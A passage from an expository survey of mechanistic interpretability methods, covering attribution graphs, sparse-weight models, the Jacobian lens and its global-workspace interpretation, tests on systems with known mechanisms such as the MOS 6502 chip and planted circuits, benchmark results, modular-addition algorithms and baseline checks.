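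Later work has addressed some of these gaps. Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic extended the graphs to attention in 2025. An attention head's score for two positions is a product of two vectors, so they could split it into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model so that each head attends to only a few tokens, which left fewer intermediate steps in the graphs. Another proposal, a sparse mixture of linear transforms, replaces features with operations. In arithmetic, for example, "add 3" may be a more natural component than a separate feature for each possible result. Wu and Barez (2026) adapted EAP-IG to single prompts, which lets researchers find a circuit for one query without training transcoders.

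### Training networks with sparse weights

All of these methods look for a sparse description of a dense network. Researchers can also train the network to be sparse from the start. An early attempt, the softmax linear unit, changed the activation function so that the most active units suppressed the others. More units then seemed to represent one thing each. But the suppressed units still carried mixtures of features at low activity, which the next normalisation step amplified.

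Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI constrained the weights instead. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number kept until fewer than 1% remained. The circuits in these models were small enough to understand. One model, trained on Python code, had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early unit responded to any quotation mark, and another distinguished single from double marks. A later attention head used the first unit to find the opening mark and copied the second unit's signal to the end of the string.

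Ablating these circuits damaged the behaviour, and the circuits could perform it with the rest of the network fixed at its average value. They are closer to a wiring diagram than anything researchers have extracted from a dense model, because an absent connection is exactly zero rather than a weak effect that researchers chose to ignore.

But sparsity makes the models worse at their task. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between performance and circuit size, but Barez and colleagues report that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. Training them also takes much more computation than training ordinary models. A circuit found in a sparse model may not explain how a dense model works, because the dense model may close quotation marks equally well in a different way.

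### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the intermediate results of a computation without tracing the whole circuit. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they searched for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, relies on the same kind of gradient as attribution patching but averages it over many contexts. For layer $\ell$ it computes

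$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

which is the average effect that a small change in the residual stream at position $t$ has on the final layer at the same or any later position $t'$. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging matters because it favours concepts that the model could talk about in many contexts over those that happen to affect the output in one.

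An older method, the logit lens, applies a model's output step directly to an intermediate layer. It works poorly in earlier layers, which may use different directions for the same concept. The Jacobian lens corrects for this difference, but its readings were still noisy in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, and in the last layers they mostly showed the next token.

Only a few of the lens's directions are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions. It isn't a subspace in the mathematical sense, because there are more token directions than dimensions, and together they may span the whole residual stream. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer.

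Researchers have compared the J-space to the global workspace, which is part of a theory of conscious access in the brain. According to the theory, specialised systems for vision, language and movement work mostly in isolation and without awareness. A person becomes aware of something when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to all of these systems. The person can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

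Several experiments showed that the J-space does something similar. While Claude copied an unrelated sentence and silently worked out 3² − 2, the lens showed 9 and then 7. In a question about how many legs an animal has, replacing the direction for "ant" with the one for "spider" changed the answer from 6 to 8.

In the most telling experiment, the researchers used a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French and the country's old currency was the franc, but it kept writing in Spanish. Removing the most active J-space directions also left fluent writing largely intact but impaired tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

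Anthropic published three invited commentaries with the study. One of them, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), calls the finding a landmark. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the workspace theory, so they have a stake in seeing it confirmed, but they also list important differences between the brain's workspace and the model's. Loops between brain regions sustain activity in the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. The theory also predicts dedicated neurons with long-range connections, while the J-space shares its units with everything else in the model.

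In people, a stimulus enters awareness abruptly and in full or not at all, which the theory calls ignition. The first draft of the study didn't test for this. Gurnee and colleagues then ran more experiments, partly in response to the commentary, and found that early layers represented both readings of an ambiguous input, while later layers quickly settled on one. Their first estimate of the J-space's capacity was about 25 active concepts, far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. Many of those concepts overlapped, and a later analysis found around six distinct ideas.

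In another commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that the model has a privileged set of representations but doubt that the evidence shows a single workspace. The lens selects directions for their influence on what the model will output, so we would expect them to be unusually influential. Each direction might work through a separate mechanism. This is a serious objection to the claim that the J-space broadcasts information, although it doesn't explain why the model kept writing in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues also found no evidence of the separate specialised systems that a workspace is supposed to connect. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain about it.

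Nanda reproduced the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which makes them much more convincing. He also considered a simpler explanation for some of them. A model might answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne by adding a general direction for Frenchness to one for capital cities, without first identifying France. In that case, changing "France" and changing "Paris" should work about equally well. Changing "France" worked much better in Claude's middle layers, which suggests a real intermediate step, but the two worked about equally well for some prompts in Qwen.

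He expects the lens to miss concepts that don't correspond to a single token and to produce many false positives. He also points out that it finds variables but not algorithms. It can show that a model computed 21 and then 42 on the way to an answer, but researchers still have to trace the circuit to learn which heads and units did the multiplication.

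## Trying the methods on systems whose workings are known

Nobody can look up how the circuits of a crab's stomach work or how GPT-2's attention heads pick a name, so a plausible but wrong account of either is hard to catch. Researchers can check whether a method makes such errors by running it on a system they already understand. If the method misses a known mechanism, or finds one in a system that has none, its results on brains and language models deserve little weight.

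Suppose a method gives a positive result in 90% of systems that have a certain mechanism and in 80% of those that don't. If we initially think there is a 50% chance that a system has the mechanism, a positive result raises that probability only to 53%. If the method gave false positives in only 5% of systems without the mechanism, a positive result would raise it to 95%. Researchers need to test the method on systems whose workings are known to estimate its false positive rate. Passing such a test is weaker evidence for a method than failing is against it, because the test systems are usually simpler than the ones people want to explain.

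### A microprocessor as a test animal

In the best-known test of this kind, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Hobbyists had photographed the chip, identified 3,510 switching transistors and written a simulator that tracks every one. Jonas and Kording ran three video games on the simulator (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall), treating each game as a behaviour and each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike.

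Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. To add two numbers, for example, it sends the contents of two registers (small memory stores) to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked how close each neuroscience method would come to this description.

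For the lesion experiment, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Lesioning any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 others each stopped two games and 186 each stopped only one. Lesioning any of the rest had no effect. A transistor could stop only Donkey Kong because it is necessary for an instruction that the other two games didn't use while loading. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that the transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

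| Method | Result | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Connectomics | Sorting transistors in one region by their connections gave several types, including some that store state and some that mostly invert signals | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't explain how it carries out an instruction |
| Tuning curves | A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel | The five published examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
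| Correlations | Weak between pairs of transistors but strong across a group of 64, as in many recordings of neurons | Simple switches can produce this pattern, so it reveals little about the computation |
| Regional averages | Rhythms that differed between regions and resembled brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Correctly linked the registers to the accumulator, which holds results, but also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently | True and false links looked the same |
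| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Six components, some of which followed the clock or the signal for reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but finding them doesn't reveal what the chip computes |

Most of these results are true but limited, and they would look respectable in a paper about brains. Nobody could have built the simulator without the wiring diagram. But none of the methods recovered the hierarchy of instructions, adders and gates.

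One objection is that brains differ from processors. Jonas and Kording agree that neurons are noisier and slower than transistors, have many more inputs, and work in parallel on a far greater scale. But they argue that the chip should be easier to analyse because it is small, deterministic and open to any experiment. This answers the objection well on noise and access, but not on lesions. Brains usually survive the loss of one cell, and neighbouring cells often do related work, so neuroscientists tend to lesion whole areas. The experiment therefore gives more reason for caution about ablating single units than about lesions in general.

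Jonas and Kording also accept the objection that three games are too few behaviours, especially as the simulator only loaded them and nobody played. If they could have made the chip do nothing but add, the lesions might have revealed the adder. They point out that neuroscientists can rarely isolate a single computation either, although some tasks, such as judging the direction of moving dots, come fairly close. They also applied each method mostly on its own, whereas the evidence for the fly's heading circuit came from combining several methods with a theory.

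The study is strong evidence against using these methods naively, one at a time and without a hypothesis, which is how Jonas and Kording say they used them. Some coverage went further. The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) notes that the cover of The Economist called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty".

### Compiled and planted circuits

Interpretability researchers can build a transformer that runs a known algorithm, so they can test their methods on systems much closer to the ones they want to understand. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. A program might compute, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream and assigns each step to particular attention heads or MLP units, so researchers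 know exactly how the model computes its output. But the weights are far tidier than those produced by training, so a method could succeed on them and fail on an ordinary model.

Rohan Gupta and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with InterpBench, a collection of transformers trained to contain a given circuit. The training repeatedly swaps a component's activations between inputs. If the component belongs to the circuit, the output must change as the program predicts; otherwise, it must stay the same. The resulting weights look more like those of a normal model.

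In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested methods on a planted circuit of this kind for the indirect-object task and on four ordinary language models. For the planted circuit, they used AUROC to score how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the others, where guessing should give 0.5. The true circuits in the ordinary models are unknown, so for those they measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and calculated the average distance from the full model's value of 1. They call this the circuit–model distance (CMD), and 0 is best.

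| Method | Planted circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | Same task in Qwen 2.5: CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Patching each edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.69 |

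The last method links components whose vectors are similar, without any intervention. It was barely better than chance on Qwen, yet on the planted circuit it tied with the version of EAP-IG that did best across the benchmark's ordinary models. High faithfulness therefore does not reliably show that a method has found the right edges. Exact patching measures the true effect of each edge, but it did worse than guessing on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of changing many edges together. They also had to give the method fewer examples because it was so slow. The planted-circuit results come from a single circuit, and the random ranking missed its expected score by 0.06, so small differences in that column mean little.

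### What the leaderboard rewards

The benchmark has a public leaderboard, and scores have risen quickly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams improved on the original methods by averaging several of them, or by discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported first place with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a ranking of components while randomly varying how many it may keep, so one ranking has to work at every circuit size. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve, which is a different measure from CMD. A circuit that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would score 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the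 right answer several times more strongly than the model they are supposed to explain.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and point out that a random ranking scores about 0.25. Its faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit contains half the model and then climbs to 1, so the area under its curve is a triangle of $\tfrac12 \times 0.5 \times 1$. Small circuits, the ones people can hope to understand, hardly affect the score.

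*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own method beats the leader's published circuits on CMD, which penalises overshooting. The method patches sets of components together and holds some later components at their original values, so that backups can't react. Without this precaution, the main name movers in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit score only 0.14 and their backups 0.74. With it, the main name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also subtract the damage that removing a circuit does to other tasks, a sensible check that few circuit studies make. They designed that measure along with the method that does well on it, so it would be good to see others use it.

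The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, averaged over layers. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| What researchers swapped | Continent of a city | Position of the answer | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to pass the test (distributed alignment search) | 75% | 77% | 54% |
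| Selected units | 68% | 66% | 47% |
| Selected SAE features | 64% | 58% | 38% |
| Selected principal components | 62% | 53% | 37% |
| The whole activation vector | 53% | 46% | 35% |
| Nonlinear features, from the 2025 competition | 83% | 81% | not reported |

SAE features did no better than plain units, consistent with the disappointing results from probing. The nonlinear features did best, but Arad and colleagues warn that the mapping may have learned the variable itself, as flexible mappings can. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for methods trained without the answer. Its method divides activation space into regions, each with its own local directions, and isolated a city's continent better than the trained directions did.

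Nobody knows whether Llama computes a carried 1 when it adds. Claude's attribution graph suggests that Claude adds without one. A low score in the last column could mean either that the methods are weak or that the variable doesn't exist, and only a model with a variable deliberately built in could show which explanation is right.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In a few cases, researchers have worked out the algorithm of a network that nobody designed. The most thoroughly studied is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 7 + 8 = 3 on a 12-hour dial. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and found that it turned each number $a$ into an angle $wa$, represented by its cosine and sine. It then combined the two numbers with the identities

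$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

and scored each possible answer $c$ by

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. On the 12-hour dial, $w$ is 30 degrees, so 7 and 8 become 210 and 240 degrees. They add up to 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, which is the angle for 3.

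With 113 numbers and only the angle $w = 360°/113$, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network widened this gap by combining several multiples of that angle, mainly 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that removing these multiples damaged the network's answers and that removing the others did not.

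This looked like the answer for the task, but it was the answer for that network. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that other networks trained on modular addition used a different procedure. They called Nanda's algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the average of the two points:

$$\tfrac12(\cos wa + \cos wb) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}$$

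The same holds for the sines. For 7 and 8, the average lies at 225 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 450 degrees again. The first factor on the right is the average's distance from the centre, so the signal depends on how far apart the numbers are. That distance is 0.97 for 7 and 8, but 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average falls exactly on the centre and has no angle. A real network avoids this problem by using several frequencies, since two numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another.

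Both kinds of network represent single numbers in circles, which could make them seem to work in the same way. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by checking whether the strength of the right answer depended on $a - b$. Some networks ran several copies of an algorithm in parallel, and small changes in width or in the strength of attention could change which algorithm a network used. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Even if they are right, researchers need to know which version a network uses to predict which sums will be hard for it.

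### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

An untrained network is another test case with a known answer, because it has learned nothing. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the SAEs' automatic interpretability scores and reconstruction quality were similar to those for the trained models.

The features of a random network can still be easy to label because text is already full of structure. Random weights scramble the tokens but keep different tokens apart, so an SAE can find a direction that is active on "the" or on full stops, and a language model will describe it correctly. The usual scores therefore can't show whether a feature reflects something the model learned, though the SAEs may still have found such features in the trained models. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks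 as a routine control. They also want measures of how abstract a feature is, since a feature for irony would be much harder to get from scrambled tokens than a feature for a word.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the SAE instead of the model. Some of its baselines fix the feature directions at or near random values, and another fixes the part that decides when each feature activates. They scored close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Part of each baseline was still trained, but the comparison suggests that the learned directions contribute little to these scores. On synthetic data with known features, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

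That last test is the most damaging to SAEs because it directly measures what people hoped they would do. Its relevance to language models depends on how closely the synthetic features resemble real ones, which nobody can currently check.

### Several circuits that pass the same tests

A method may also find a circuit that passes every test even though a quite different circuit would pass too. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, keeping the networks small enough that they could enumerate the possible circuits instead of searching for one. They found many circuits that reproduced the whole network's behaviour, and many ways to interpret a single circuit as logic gates. When they started with candidate algorithms and looked for activations that matched them, several incompatible algorithms passed the tests of causal abstraction.

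Putting the two XOR networks described earlier side by side in one network shows how this happens. Units $h_1$ and $h_2$ detect "the first input only" and "the second only", while $h_3$ and $h_4$ detect "at least one" and "both". The network outputs yes if $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - h_4$ exceeds 0.5.

| Inputs | Whole network | Only $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Only $h_3$ and $h_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
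| Exactly one | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 16 ways to keep or delete the four units, six give the right answer to every input. In two of the six, the pairs in the table, deleting either remaining unit would cause errors. The pairs share no units and suggest different algorithms. Someone who found one pair and tested its accuracy would have no reason to look for the other.

The completeness test would help here, because deleting $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the whole network leaves its answers intact, which the first pair alone can't explain. The labels are also ambiguous. In the first pair, the output could be computing "$h_1$ or $h_2$" or "exactly one of $h_1$ and $h_2$", since the two are never active together. A researcher would have to force both on at once to learn that it is "or".

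Whether this matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour needs a circuit that works, even if others exist. But someone who claims to have found how the network computes XOR needs to rule out the other, incompatible answer.

Similar problems occur in larger models. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studies Mamba-2, a non-transformer language model, and finds that intervening on a nearly separate set of heads has at least as large an effect as intervening on the set first identified. It compares each effect with that of intervening on random sets of the same size, so the size of the intervention alone doesn't explain the match.

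But two methods can find different circuits because one of them has failed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares ACDC and EAP-IG at the same number of edges. In the four larger of its five models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept 2–15%. EAP-IG needed many more edges to do as well. Low overlap between those circuits is therefore not evidence of two valid explanations. A fair comparison has to match the circuits on performance as well as size.

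### A checklist of baselines

Neuroscientists can't record from an untrained brain, so they have to construct data that lack the structure they are looking for. Shuffling labels is often too crude, because it also destroys ordinary properties such as the smoothness of activity over time. In 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham proposed generating artificial recordings that keep the real data's correlations across times, neurons and conditions but are otherwise random. If a method finds rotations in the artificial recordings as strong as those in the real data, the correlations are enough to explain them.

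| Question | Brain data | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method find the same thing where it doesn't exist? | Run the whole analysis on noise with the experiment's own timing, and on random data that keep the simpler correlations | Run it on an untrained network, and with random directions in place of learned ones |
| Does it find a mechanism that does exist? | Simulate recordings from a known model, with a realistic number of neurons and amount of noise | Use a compiled program or a planted circuit |
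| Would any other component do? | Silence or stimulate nearby sites | Ablate random sets of the same size |
| Is the effect specific? | Test a task that shouldn't need the component | Measure the damage to other tasks |
| Is there another answer? | Refit with different starting values, numbers of factors and samples of neurons | Repeat with new random seeds, then search again with the first circuit excluded |
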